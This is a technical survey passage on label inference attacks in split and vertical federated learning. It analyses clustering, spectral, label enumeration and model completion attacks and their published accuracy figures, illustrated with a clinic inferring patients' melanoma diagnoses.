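An adversary who knows the prevalence can improve on this by ranking patients on the difference between their two distances and flagging only the top 30. In the Gaussian example, about half of those would have melanoma. Ranking helps because all patients share the same two references. If the harmless reference lies unusually far from its class mean, every patient looks closer to melanoma than they should, but their order does not change. The ranking has an AUC of about 0.92, even though the plain rule mislabels one patient in five.

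No choice of threshold removes all of the error caused by noise in the two references. The references also define the direction along which the adversary compares patients, and noise tilts that direction away from the line between the true means. With equally common classes and the best possible threshold, the error would be about 15%.

### What the experiments measured

Published accuracy figures for these attacks are easy to misread because a similar rule can be applied to gradients, as in Erdoğan and colleagues' attack. Shabbir and colleagues' overview table lists the attack by Liu, Lyu and colleagues as gradient-based, although elsewhere they describe three versions of it that use smashed data. Shabbir and colleagues give no accuracy figure for distance matching on activations.

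The closest available measurements come from Liu and Lyu's clustering attack. It starts with one reference per class and gives each activation the label of the nearest reference, which is the matching rule. It then replaces each reference with the average of the activations assigned to it and repeats. For a cut at the last layer, Liu and Lyu report 100% accuracy on the training samples of all six datasets when the attack uses gradients. When it uses activations, accuracy on training samples ranges from 62.1% on Fashion-MNIST to 99.9% on photographs of cats and dogs. On new samples, it reaches 88.9% on handwritten digits, far above the 26.0% already mentioned for CIFAR-100. Their results for a cut right after the first layer, such as 96.4% on the tissue images, also come from gradients, so they don't show how well the attack would work on activations there.

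These figures don't show how accurate the attack would have been if Liu and Lyu had stopped after the first assignment. The later steps have little to correct when the clusters are tight, as they probably were for the training photographs of cats and dogs. For loose clusters, the Gaussian calculation suggests that matching to one reference would be noticeably less accurate than the published figures, and that its accuracy would vary a good deal with the reference the adversary had.

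Shabbir and colleagues count the work among attacks that don't depend on a particular dataset or architecture. An adversary can apply the matching rule to any activations, but the wide range of accuracy on new samples suggests that the data matter, even if the weakness of the CIFAR-100 network may explain some of that range.

The position of the cut also matters. Liu and Lyu made three-dimensional plots of activations from networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found that the points spread out as the cut moved towards the input. They warn that comparing samples directly may not work when the cut is near the input, so they average over many unlabelled activations instead. According to Shabbir and colleagues, Liu, Lyu and colleagues also pass the activations through a pre-trained model before matching, which improves accuracy even when the cut is far from the output.

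## What does clustering add, and can it work without any labelled examples?

A clinic that compares each patient with one labelled melanoma and one labelled harmless lesion makes no use of the other 998 activations it holds. Clustering uses all of them by sorting them into groups of nearby activations, so the clinic needs to find only one label for each group instead of one for each patient.

### How k-means replaces a noisy reference

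Liu and Lyu's attack uses k-means, a standard clustering method that represents each of $K$ groups by its average, the centroid. K-means tries to make the total squared distance between activations and their centroids small:

$$E = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{z \in C_j} \lVert z - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centroid. Liu and Lyu set $K$ to the number of classes and proceed as follows:

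1. Take the activation of one labelled example per class as the starting centroids.
2. Assign every activation to the nearest centroid.
3. Replace each centroid with the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Give every activation the label of the labelled example in its cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase $E$, so the procedure always ends, though the final grouping may not be the best one.

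The first pass through step 2 is the same as matching to the nearest reference, which mislabelled about 20% of samples in the earlier Gaussian example with 128 dimensions and class means 6 apart. Suppose the adversary also has 500 unlabelled samples of each class. A single reference typically lies 11.3 from its class mean, whereas random noise shifts an average of 500 samples by only about 0.5. The mislabelled samples also pull each centroid about 1.2 towards the other class, but because both centroids move inwards, the boundary halfway between them stays near the middle. One round of averaging typically reduces the error to about 1% or less, and a few more reduce it to about 0.15%, compared with 0.13% for the exact class means.

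Averaging can't correct a misleading cluster name, though. If k-means runs on the eight early activations from the table of invented examples, starting from the melanoma at $(3, 0)$ and the harmless lesion at $(-3, 0)$, it puts the four activations with a positive first coordinate in the melanoma cluster and gets six of the eight labels right. If it starts from the melanoma at $(-1, 0)$ and the harmless lesion at $(1, 0)$, it finds the same two clusters but swaps their names, so only those two labelled examples get the right label.

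With more than two classes, two labelled examples can also end up in the same cluster. Liu and Lyu's pseudocode then gives that cluster whichever label it processes last and leaves another cluster without a label.

### Early results on small networks

Liu and Lyu ran the attack in 2022 on six image datasets, with the cut at the last layer and one labelled example per class. The table shows the percentage of labels the attack inferred correctly from smashed data, next to the complete network's accuracy on new images.

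| Dataset | Classes | Attack, training images | Attack, new images | Complete network, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.7 | 72.3 | 79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81.4 | 26.0 | 50 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 99.9 | 87.6 | 88 |
| Tissue images (cancer) | 2 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 81 |

On the last four datasets, the attack was 12 to 55 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones. The CIFAR-100 network could correctly classify only half of the new photographs, yet the attack recovered 81.4% of the training labels, so many of those must be labels the network could not have predicted without training on them. Patients in the training data are therefore at greater risk than later patients. An unusual melanoma that looks harmless may still be grouped with other melanomas because training moved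 its activation there.

On new images, the attack was nearly as accurate as the complete network for cats and dogs and somewhat less accurate for CIFAR-10. On the tissue images, it was 4 points more accurate than the network, which is too large a difference to be due to chance in the selection of the 3,369 test images. Perhaps the network's last layer had overfitted, so that choosing the nearest centroid generalised better than using the trained weights. On CIFAR-100, the attack was only about half as accurate as the network. Liu and Lyu had deliberately reused the CIFAR-10 architecture there to test the attack on an inaccurate model, and they attribute the low figure to the model's quality.

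On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, the attack did about equally well on training and new images, but much worse than the complete network on both. For Fashion-MNIST, the network's last layer could separate kinds of clothing that k-means could not, so the classes were probably separable without forming compact groups. Too little training is probably not the reason, since this network trained for 150 passes over the data, more than any of the others. Depth may matter more. The network for these two datasets had 7 layers, while the others had 15 or 19, so they had more layers left to pull each class together once the classes were separable. Some kinds of clothing, such as shirts and coats, also look alike, which may make them harder to cluster.

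The attack on smashed data became more accurate as the cut moved towards the output and as training went on, as expected from the geometry. Attacks on gradients work best early in training, so an adversary could use gradients first and smashed data once training has finished. Principal component analysis improved the attack on three datasets and also makes k-means faster, but an adversary with one labelled example per class has no good way to tell how many dimensions to keep.

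### Later results on other networks

These figures come from four small convolutional networks, and Liu and Lyu don't report how much the figures vary between training runs. Four years later, Liu and colleagues ran the clustering attack on five datasets with other networks. One dataset, GTSRB, contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The other four have ten classes each and include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The ranges show the variation that Liu and colleagues report.

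| Dataset | Bottom model | Complete network | Attack, cut at second-to-last layer | Attack, cut at fifth-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 97.0% | 94.7 ± 4.7% | 85.5 ± 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 60.1% | 37.9 ± 7.4% | 18.7 ± 3.9% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet | 73.4% | 44.3 ± 10.8% | 13.8 ± 0.7% |
| SVHN | LeNet | 89.8% | 73.0 ± 8.2% | 20.5 ± 6.2% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional network | 72.5% | 55.5 ± 4.7% | 36.3 ± 3.2% |

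The CIFAR-10 result is far below both 2022 figures, 99.7% for training images and 72.3% for new ones. The later network was less accurate, and the cut was probably a little further from the output, but the attack lost much more accuracy than the network did. On MNIST, though, the attack did better than in 2022. An attack can therefore recover training labels almost perfectly, as Liu and Lyu found, but this is not typical.

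Guessing would get about 2% of the traffic signs right if all 43 kinds were equally common, so 36.3% is still more than 15 times chance. But the 13.8% for CINIC-10 is hardly better than guessing.

### Starting without labelled examples

K-means can also start from randomly chosen activations. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used it this way to test a defence in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*. Their adversary has the trained bottom model and many unlabelled inputs but no labels.

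Random starting points are less reliable than references. If ten classes are equally common, the chance that ten random activations include exactly one from each class is $10!/10^{10}$, or about 0.04%. Some classes will usually start with two centroids and others with none. Later steps may repair this, but a centroid can remain stuck between two distant classes. Even without labels, an adversary can run k-means many times and keep the grouping with the smallest $E$.

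The harder problem is to work out which label each cluster represents. Zheng and colleagues skip this step by scoring their attack with whichever assignment of labels to clusters gives the highest accuracy. Suppose a real adversary finds ten perfect clusters of equal size and assigns the ten labels to them at random. On average, one cluster will get the right label, so the expected accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing without the activations. The adversary would still know which patients share a diagnosis, and learning one patient's diagnosis would reveal everyone else's in that cluster.

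When some classes are more common than others, cluster sizes can indicate which class each cluster represents. Liu and Lyu suggest this for tasks such as anomaly detection, although they used labelled examples in all six of their experiments. If a clinic knows that about 70% of its patients have one condition, 20% a second and 10% a third, it can match clusters of 690, 205 and 105 patients to those conditions. If the three conditions are about equally common, small clustering errors can change the order of the cluster sizes and lead the clinic to assign the wrong conditions.

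### The spectral attack on two unequal classes

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, designed an attack for two-class tasks in which positives are rare, such as predicting purchases after an advertisement. The adversary needs to know only which class is rarer. For each batch of activations, it does the following:

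1. Compute the average activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors vary most, using singular value decomposition.
3. Score each activation by its distance from the average along that direction, $s = |(z - \mu)\cdot v|$.
4. Divide the scores into two clusters, and label the larger cluster negative and the smaller one positive.

In the clinic's data, 3% of lesions are melanomas, so the overall average is close to the mean of the harmless ones. If the class means are 6 apart, the harmless mean is 0.18 from the overall average and the melanoma mean is 5.82 from it. Melanomas therefore get high scores, as long as $v$ points from one class towards the other.

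Whether it does depends on how common melanomas are. If the two class means are a distance $D$ apart, a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is positive and each class has variance $s_0^2$ along the line between the means, then the total variance along that line is

$$s_0^2 + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)D^2.$$

With $s_0 = 1$, $D = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the variance along the line between the means is 2.05. If differences in lighting produce a variance of 4 in some other direction, the attack will choose that direction and give high scores to patients photographed in unusual lighting. If melanomas were as common as harmless lesions, the variance along the line between the means would be 10, and the attack would choose the right direction. A rare class is therefore hard to find, although it is easy to name once found.

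Sun and colleagues base the attack on a lemma about mixtures of two distributions. It guarantees a useful threshold if

$$\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either class in any direction. Fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of each class then falls on the wrong side of the threshold. When 10% of samples are positive, the means must be at least $7.7\sigma$ apart, and when 3% are positive, at least $14.1\sigma$. Even then, the guarantee would allow the clinic up to 29 false alarms along with its 30 melanomas. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the attack may also work when the classes are closer together.

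Sun and colleagues tested the attack on the advertising datasets Criteo and Avazu, using a network with five layers on the adversary's side and three on the label holder's. On Criteo, the attack's AUC was about 0.78 at the last two layers of the bottom model, close to that of the complete network. On Avazu, where about 15% of examples are positive, it was 0.726, compared with 0.753 for the complete network on new samples. The adversary could therefore rank users almost as well as the whole network without any labels. An AUC of 0.78 still leaves a lot of doubt about any one user, because if you pair a buyer with a non-buyer, the attack ranks them in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time.

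Their result for equally common classes is harder to explain. They removed negative samples from Criteo until half were positive, and the adversary labelled the higher-scoring cluster positive. The attack reached an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.783 for the complete network. But when the classes are equally common, the overall average lies midway between the class means, so both classes should be about equally far from it. The attack could still work if positive activations were more spread out than negative ones. Or the experiments may have left out the absolute value, as the pseudocode does. The two classes would then have scores of opposite sign, but the direction of $v$ is arbitrary, so the adversary would need other information to tell which sign means a purchase.

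### Trying every possible name

When classes are equally common, the Label Enumeration Attack by Jiang and colleagues uses gradients to match each cluster to a label. Unlike the other attacks in this section, it clusters the adversary's own features instead of smashed data. For handwritten digits, for example, these features are the pixels in the adversary's part of each image.

Jiang and colleagues then try every way of assigning the labels to the clusters. For each assignment, the adversary copies its untrained model and computes the gradient the copy's weights would receive in the first round of training if those labels were true. It also records the gradient from the real first round, which results from the label holder's true labels. The assignment whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity to the real gradient is probably correct. The adversary finishes training that copy on the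 inferred labels and can use it to label new samples.

This works because the gradient contains the factor $p - y$, whose sign depends on the label. With two classes and an untrained model that predicts 0.5 for every sample, swapping the names of the clusters reverses every sign and changes nothing else, so the gradient for the wrong assignment points in exactly the opposite direction. In practice the contrast is weaker, because the clusters contain errors and the other parties' outputs also influence the real predictions. In an experiment on breast tumours where the label holder had its own top model, the cosine similarity was 0.87 for the right assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one. Comparing the weights after training distinguished the two assignments much less clearly, with similarities of 0.75 and 0.69. For logistic regression, a simpler model, comparing weights even favoured the wrong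 assignment.

Ten classes allow $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ assignments. To reduce that number, Jiang and colleagues name two clusters at a time. The first cluster of a pair can have any of the ten labels and the second any of the remaining nine, which makes 90 possibilities. Once the adversary has settled on the best, eight labels remain for the next pair. The total is

$$10\cdot 9 + 8\cdot 7 + 6\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 1 = 190.$$

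The adversary trains one model for each pair of classes, with a third output for samples in neither class, and combines the five models to label an image. A mistake on an early pair affects later ones because the correct label is no longer available to them. The shorter search took about 82 minutes on a desktop computer for ten digits, while Jiang and colleagues estimated that the full search would have taken about three years.

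The attack doesn't need labelled examples, but it does have other requirements:

- The adversary must know how many classes there are and what they are called.
- Its features must form clusters that match the classes before any joint training.
- It must keep its starting weights and observe the gradient from the first round. It can't begin the attack after training if it has not saved these.
- If the label holder trains a top model, the starting weights of that model must all be positive, and the adversary must choose positive weights for its own imitation of it.

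The last condition is a serious restriction, because common methods for initialising a network draw positive and negative weights equally often.

In the experiment on the ten handwritten digits, the adversary saw 18 of the 28 strips of pixels in each image, and 88.7% of its cluster assignments were correct. The finished attack labelled 94.0% of new images correctly when the label holder only added up the parties' outputs, and 82.8% when it trained a top model. The jointly trained networks reached 95.2% and 94.7% in the same two settings. The attack can be more accurate than the clusters it starts from, because a model trained on mostly correct labels may learn the general pattern without reproducing all of the errors.

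Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. On a dataset of loan applicants, the attack's accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 94.0%, but Jiang and colleagues note that one class is about ten times as common as the other, so always choosing the common class would be right about 91% of the time. They also report a large advantage over model completion, but they gave that method none of the labelled examples it needs, so it did no better than random guessing.

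Jiang and colleagues suggest that the label holder could secretly swap the labels before training and swap them back after each prediction, so that the gradients indicate the wrong class names. This doesn't help when the classes differ greatly in size, as with the loan applicants, because the adversary can name the clusters by counting their members. It also doesn't help if the adversary has a labelled example for each cluster.

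In principle, an adversary could use this method to name clusters of smashed data. It would save its starting weights and first gradient, wait for the bottom model to finish training, cluster the activations and compare the possible assignments of labels to clusters. The attack could then work on data whose raw features don't form clusters.

### When clusters and classes do not match

K-means has trouble with classes of very different sizes, even when they lie far apart. Consider the clinic's 970 harmless lesions and 30 melanomas, and suppose that their activations differ only along the line between the class means. The means are again 6 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. There are two places where k-means can stop:

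| | Melanomas in the melanoma cluster | Harmless lesions in the melanoma cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Start near the true class means | 30 | About 2 |
| Start with about 200 harmless lesions in the melanoma cluster | 30 | About 220 |

In the second case, most members of the melanoma cluster are harmless, so their average lies much closer to the harmless mean than to the melanoma mean. The boundary halfway between the two centroids therefore cuts through the harmless lesions, and the next round of averaging leaves it there. An adversary with one noisy reference per class could easily start here, since matching at a 20% error rate produces 194 false alarms. More unlabelled patients would not help if the proportions stayed the same. Flagging only the patients closest to the melanoma centroid would help, but the clinic would need to know roughly how many melanomas to expect.

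A class may also consist of several groups. Harmless lesions include ordinary moles and age spots, which look different. If the clinic runs k-means with two clusters, one may contain moles and the other both age spots and melanomas. Using three clusters could solve this, but each cluster then needs a name, and one labelled harmless lesion can name only one of the two harmless clusters. The problem should be worst when the cut is near the input, before the network has brought the groups together. When Liu and colleagues merged existing classes into broader ones, such as airplanes and ships into "transport", the attack's accuracy fell as a multiple of chance, although the highest possible multiple also falls when there are fewer classes.

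Finally, the adversary may not know how many clusters to look for. It can't choose the number that minimizes $E$, because $E$ reaches zero when every activation has its own cluster. A party to the training usually knows the number of classes, but the label holder can hide it by dividing each class into several invented ones. In *Split Unlearning* (2023), a client replaces each true label with several masked labels before sending them to the server, which then uses clustering to try to work out which masked labels represent the same true label. By the stricter of two measures, the server's accuracy was 16% higher on average when it knew the number of true labels.

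*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and also adds random noise to the activations. In its experiments, the combination reduced the success rate of clustering attacks to 0%. That figure doesn't show how much of the protection comes from hiding the number of classes and how much from the noise.

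## How can a few labels and a pre-trained model recover the rest?

Matching and clustering both rely on plain distances between activations. These distances can mislead when the classes are separable but don't form compact groups, as probably happened when Liu and Lyu clustered the activations from Fashion-MNIST. An adversary may do better with a network that already responds to the differences between classes. The adversary can pass the activations through a separate model pre-trained for another task, or build on its own bottom model, which the label holder's gradients have already adapted to the labels.

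### Passing smashed data through a separate model

Liu, Lyu and colleagues use a separate model in one version of their similarity-based attack. As Shabbir and colleagues describe it, the adversary feeds each activation $z$ into a pre-trained model $h$, does the same with its reference activations $r_i$, and compares the outputs:

$$\hat{y} = y_j, \qquad j = \arg\min_i \lVert h(z) - h(r_i) \rVert^2 .$$

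This is nearest-reference matching, except that $h$ transforms the activations first. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the irregularity of the lesion's border and the brightness of the photograph. The melanoma reference is $(2, 9)$, the harmless reference is $(0, 1)$, and a new patient with a melanoma has the activation $(2, 2)$. The squared distances are 49 to the melanoma reference and 5 to the harmless one, so plain matching wrongly chooses the harmless label. If $h$ divides the brightness by 10, the distances become 0.49 and 4.01, and matching correctly chooses melanoma.

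A model trained on photographs of everyday objects might well do something similar, because lighting rarely changes what an object is. But a badly chosen model could shrink the border number instead and make matching worse. No choice of $h$ can restore details that the bottom model has discarded.

The activations also have to fit the input of $h$. An image model usually takes three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, while a convolutional layer may output 64 numbers at each point of a much coarser grid. The adversary could resize the grid and combine the 64 numbers into three, or skip the first layers of $h$ and feed the activations into a later layer of the right shape. Either way, $h$ receives numbers unlike those it processed in training. Shabbir and colleagues don't explain how to make this conversion and give no accuracy figures for the attack.

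The extra step makes most sense when the cut is far from the output. The activations of a photograph then still resemble a filtered copy of it, with edges and colours in their original places, and most of the layers that would group the photographs by class come after the cut. The pre-trained model partly replaces those layers. Near the output, the activations have often lost that layout and may already be grouped by class, so $h$ helps less and could even mix the groups up.

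The clinic hardly needs this attack, because it has the photographs and can run a pre-trained image model on them directly. A server in the U-shaped setting has only the activations, so the attack is more useful to it, but it needs to know the diagnosis behind at least one activation of each class.

### Putting a new top model on the trained bottom model

The clinic's bottom model has an advantage over a general image model: its training has already taught it to separate melanomas from harmless lesions. Fu and colleagues exploit this with model completion, which works as follows:

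1. The adversary takes part in the joint training as agreed and keeps its trained bottom model.
2. It attaches a few new layers with random weights, called the inference head, in place of the top model it cannot see.
3. It trains the head and the bottom model together, using a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones.
4. It runs every sample it is interested in through the completed network and takes the predicted labels.

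The new head doesn't have to resemble the hospital's top model, as long as it produces the same labels. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the few labels it needs from its own employees. For example, some of the clinic's staff may have had a mole removed at the hospital.

### How unlabelled samples help

Forty labels are very few for a network with millions of weights, so Fu and colleagues use semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled samples together. For images and numerical data they chose MixMatch, leaving out its usual flipping and cropping of images so that it also works on tables of numbers. For text they used a similar method, MixText.

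In each training step, the current network predicts class probabilities $p$ for some unlabelled samples. MixMatch then sharpens these guesses:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

Fu and colleagues set $T = 0.8$, which raises a 60% probability of melanoma to 62%. The network trains towards this sharpened guess and the process repeats, so its predictions gradually become more confident.

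MixMatch next blends pairs of samples. It draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 and computes

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1 - \lambda)y_2 ,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are known labels or sharpened guesses. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a labelled melanoma blended with a photograph guessed at 62% gives a mixed image with a target of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.62 \approx 0.92$. Training on such blends discourages abrupt changes in the predictions between one sample and another.

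The total loss is $L = L_{\text{lab}} + 50\,L_{\text{unl}}$. The labelled part is cross-entropy, and the unlabelled part is the squared difference between prediction and target, divided by the number of classes. The factor of 50 mostly compensates for how small squared differences are. With two classes, a prediction that misses its target by 0.1 adds 0.01 before weighting and 0.5 after, about the same as the loss for a labelled melanoma to which the network assigns a 60% probability of being melanoma.

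If few samples lie between the classes, this training tends to move the boundary into the gap, and the few known labels spread to the samples around them. Clustering also depends on such gaps, but this training can bend the boundary and change the activations. It can also reinforce mistakes. If the network initially classifies age spots as melanomas, sharpening makes those wrong predictions more confident.

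In SplitAUM, another attack that Shabbir and colleagues describe, the adversary runs k-means with a few labelled samples as starting centroids. It then trains its own top model on the resulting labels, which are only first guesses. It also fits this model to the gradients it received during training, so the attack doesn't rely on activations alone.

### Results on six datasets

Fu and colleagues tested model completion with two parties, each holding half of the features. For three of the image datasets, the adversary held half of every picture. The adversary's bottom model was a ResNet-18 for images, the language model BERT for text and a three-layer network for advertising data. The label holder's top model had three or four layers.

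Yahoo Answers contains questions and answers on ten topics. BHI contains small image patches of breast tissue, some of which show cancer. The figures for BHI are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged patches that show cancer with the share of cancerous patches that the attack flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels used | Attack, training samples | Attack, new samples | Complete network, new samples |
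|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (top five) | 100 | 400 | 62.7% | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 73.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Criteo | 2 | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| BHI (F1 score) | 2 | 70 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.834 |

On CIFAR-10, an attack given 40 labels recovered about 40,000 of the 50,000 training labels from half of each picture. On new pictures, it was about 20 percentage points less accurate than the complete network, partly because the complete network could use both halves.

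On the first three datasets, which contain small photographs, the attack does 17 to 20 points better on training samples than on new ones. Being in the training data therefore made a sample's label noticeably easier to infer, as in Liu and Lyu's clustering experiments. There is almost no gap on the other three datasets, which cover text, clicks and tissue. The attack seems to work there as an ordinary predictor, which gets typical cases right whether or not they were in the training data, so it probably recovers few training labels that someone couldn't have predicted from the features.

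Some of these figures need a different baseline. For CIFAR-100, the attack counts as correct if the true class is among its five best guesses, which random guessing would achieve 5% of the time. In the full BHI collection, 28% of patches show cancer, so flagging every patch would give an F1 score of 0.44. The 68% for Criteo is a good result only if clicks and non-clicks were about equally common.

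The adversary can also infer more when it has a larger share of the features. On Criteo, the attack hardly worked with an eighth of them, but its accuracy exceeded 65% with more than 35%. More labels can't fully compensate for weak features. Fu and colleagues show this by training a model on the adversary's features with all of the labels, which gives an upper limit for the attack.

They also tested an active variant, in which the adversary enlarges its own weight updates during joint training so that the top model relies more on its features. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 training pictures from 80.2% to 84.8%. Moving the cut close to the input, which left the adversary only one layer, protected the labels much better on CIFAR-10 than on Criteo's click data. The variant's accuracy fell to about 18% on CIFAR-10 but was still about 63% on Criteo, compared with 68.8% at the usual cut.

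Inferred labels can expose other information. In an experiment with records of 569 breast tumours, an adversary with 40 labels inferred the diagnoses with 86.3% accuracy. It then inferred each tumour's mean radius with 64.4% accuracy from its own features alone, and 72.4% when it added the inferred diagnoses.

### How many labels does the adversary need?

Fu and colleagues tested what the joint training contributes by repeating the attack on CIFAR-10 with a bottom model that started from random weights. They kept the architecture, labels and semi-supervised method the same. The table gives the percentage of labels each version inferred correctly.

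| Labels used | Trained bottom model, training samples | Trained bottom model, new samples | Random start, training samples | Random start, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5 | 52.4 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 55.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| 120 | 84.1 | 63.1 | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| 320 | 85.4 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

Starting from the trained bottom model with one label per class gave twice the accuracy of starting from random weights with 32. Increasing the total from 10 to 40 labels helped a lot, but the next 280 added only 5 points on training samples and less than 1 on new ones. By then, accuracy was probably limited by the half-pictures and the quality of the bottom model rather than the number of labels.

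Random initialization is a weak baseline, though. An adversary with 40 labels and no bottom model would more likely start from a public image model, and leaving out flips and crops probably hurt the randomly initialized model most. The comparison shows that joint training made the bottom model far more useful than an untrained one, but not how much better it was than a model the adversary could have downloaded.

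The attack's accuracy also depends on how well the joint training went. Kariyappa and Qureshi kept the joint training brief in their rerun, which may be why the attack was less accurate there with the same number of labels.

Fu and colleagues always gave the adversary equally many labels from each class, which is hard to arrange when one class is rare. If 3% of lesions are melanomas, the clinic would have to learn the diagnoses of about 133 random patients to find four melanomas. To find 35, the number of positive examples in the BHI experiment, it would need about 1,170 diagnoses, which is more than it has patients. It could find them with fewer diagnoses if it asked about the most suspicious lesions first.

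Training on equal numbers of labels from each class would also make the head overestimate the probability of melanoma. Suppose it gives a lesion a 90% probability, which would be accurate if both classes were equally common. The odds are then 9 to 1, and correcting for the true prevalence of 3% multiplies them by 3/97, which lowers the probability to about 22%. An adversary can make this correction if they know the prevalence. Otherwise, they will mistake many other lesions for melanoma.

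### A trained head or the nearest reference?

A head can give more weight to the directions that separate the classes, whereas distance matching treats all directions alike. Suppose the means of two equally common classes differ by 2 in each of two directions, and the activations vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Matching to the nearest class mean is wrong 31% of the time, even if the adversary knows both means exactly. The best linear head is wrong only 2.2% of the time. For Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, its weights are

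$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mu_A - \mu_B ,$$

which in this example gives the first direction 64 times the weight of the second.

However, the adversary has to estimate these weights, and a few labels are not enough. In Li and colleagues' skin-lesion network, each photograph's activation has 1,600 numbers, so even a linear head has 1,600 weights. It could fit 70 labelled examples perfectly, even if the labels were random, as long as no example's activation was a weighted sum of the others. A perfect score on those examples would therefore not show that the head works on new ones. The adversary could set some labels aside for testing, but with four per class it has hardly any to spare.

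With two classes and one labelled example of each, a linear head trained only on those examples has no advantage over nearest-reference matching. The boundary that is as far as possible from both examples lies halfway between them, and matching already uses that boundary.

Unlabelled activations can supply much of what is missing. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples belongs to one class, the covariance of all activations, ignoring their labels, is

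$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top},$$

and $\Sigma_T^{-1}\Delta$ points in the same direction as $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. The clinic can estimate $\Sigma_T$ from all of its patients without knowing a single diagnosis, so it needs labels only to estimate $\Delta$. In the two-direction example, this gives the same weights, 64 to 1. With 1,600 numbers per photograph and only 1,000 patients, the clinic would have to reduce the number of dimensions first.

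MixMatch also uses unlabelled samples to work out where the boundary should go, though it doesn't calculate a covariance matrix. That may explain much of the 65.5% that Fu and colleagues achieved with one label per class. They varied only the starting weights of the bottom model, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the unlabelled pictures from that of the new head. They also didn't try nearest-reference matching on the same activations.

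Model completion carries another risk for the adversary because it trains the bottom model along with the head. Training on a few unrepresentative labels could undo some of the grouping that the bottom model learned from tens of thousands of private labels. The adversary could avoid this by keeping the bottom model fixed and training only the head. When the classes already form tight groups, the adversary may not need a head.

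Zheng and colleagues treat clustering and training with a few labels as two ways to exploit the same weakness, namely that the activations contain too much information about the labels.

### Reading every layer instead of the last one

Model completion attaches the head to the output of the bottom model, but the clinic can read the activations of every layer it runs. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning*, tested whether using these activations helps in a related setting. Twenty clients, each with its own labelled photographs, train a network together. They send a server the weights of every layer except the last, which each client keeps private. Like the clinic, the server has a trained network without the final part, and it can run its own samples through a client's layers and read the activations.

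The server had 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 150 of them from the client under attack. The table shows the range of accuracy across two clients and three ways of distributing the classes among clients.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model completion, using the last shared layer | 34–40% |
| Classifier that uses the activations of all seven shared layers | 61–77% |
| Full attack | 68–79% |

The full attack also compares the activations of the client's network with those of a network the server makes by averaging all the clients' weights. This added 2 to 7 points, so most of the improvement over model completion came from reading all the layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that model completion did badly because each client trains its private last layer separately from the shared ones, so the shared layers' output is poorly suited to a new last layer.

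The percentages are hard to apply to split learning. Each client's data contained some classes much more often than others, so always guessing a client's most common class could have been right far more than 10% of the time, and the 150 labelled pictures would have helped the server identify that class. With the most even distribution, the full attack reached 77% on both clients, but the reported accuracy of the jointly trained networks was only 53%, so the two figures probably describe different kinds of samples. The attack also took place in the sixth of 30 training rounds, when the last shared layer may not yet have separated the classes well.

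Even so, an adversary that uses only its bottom model's output may miss label information that is easier to extract from earlier layers. The clinic can try every layer without raising its risk of detection. A server in the U-shaped setting can do the same with its own middle layers.

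## How can a server infer labels when the client keeps the last layers?

In the U-shaped setting, the server runs only the middle of the network. Even if it has thousands of public labelled photographs of skin lesions, it can't use them as reference examples or for model completion, because it doesn't have the hospital's bottom model. The attacks in this section therefore train surrogate models of the layers the server can't see.

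### What the server has besides smashed data

Let $f$ be the hospital's bottom model, $m$ the server's middle layers and $g$ the hospital's top model, so the prediction for a photograph $x$ is $g(m(f(x)))$. The server receives $z = f(x)$, computes $m(z)$ and sends the result back. During training it also receives the gradient of the loss with respect to $m(z)$, which it needs to update $m$. The server has the weights of $m$ at every training step.

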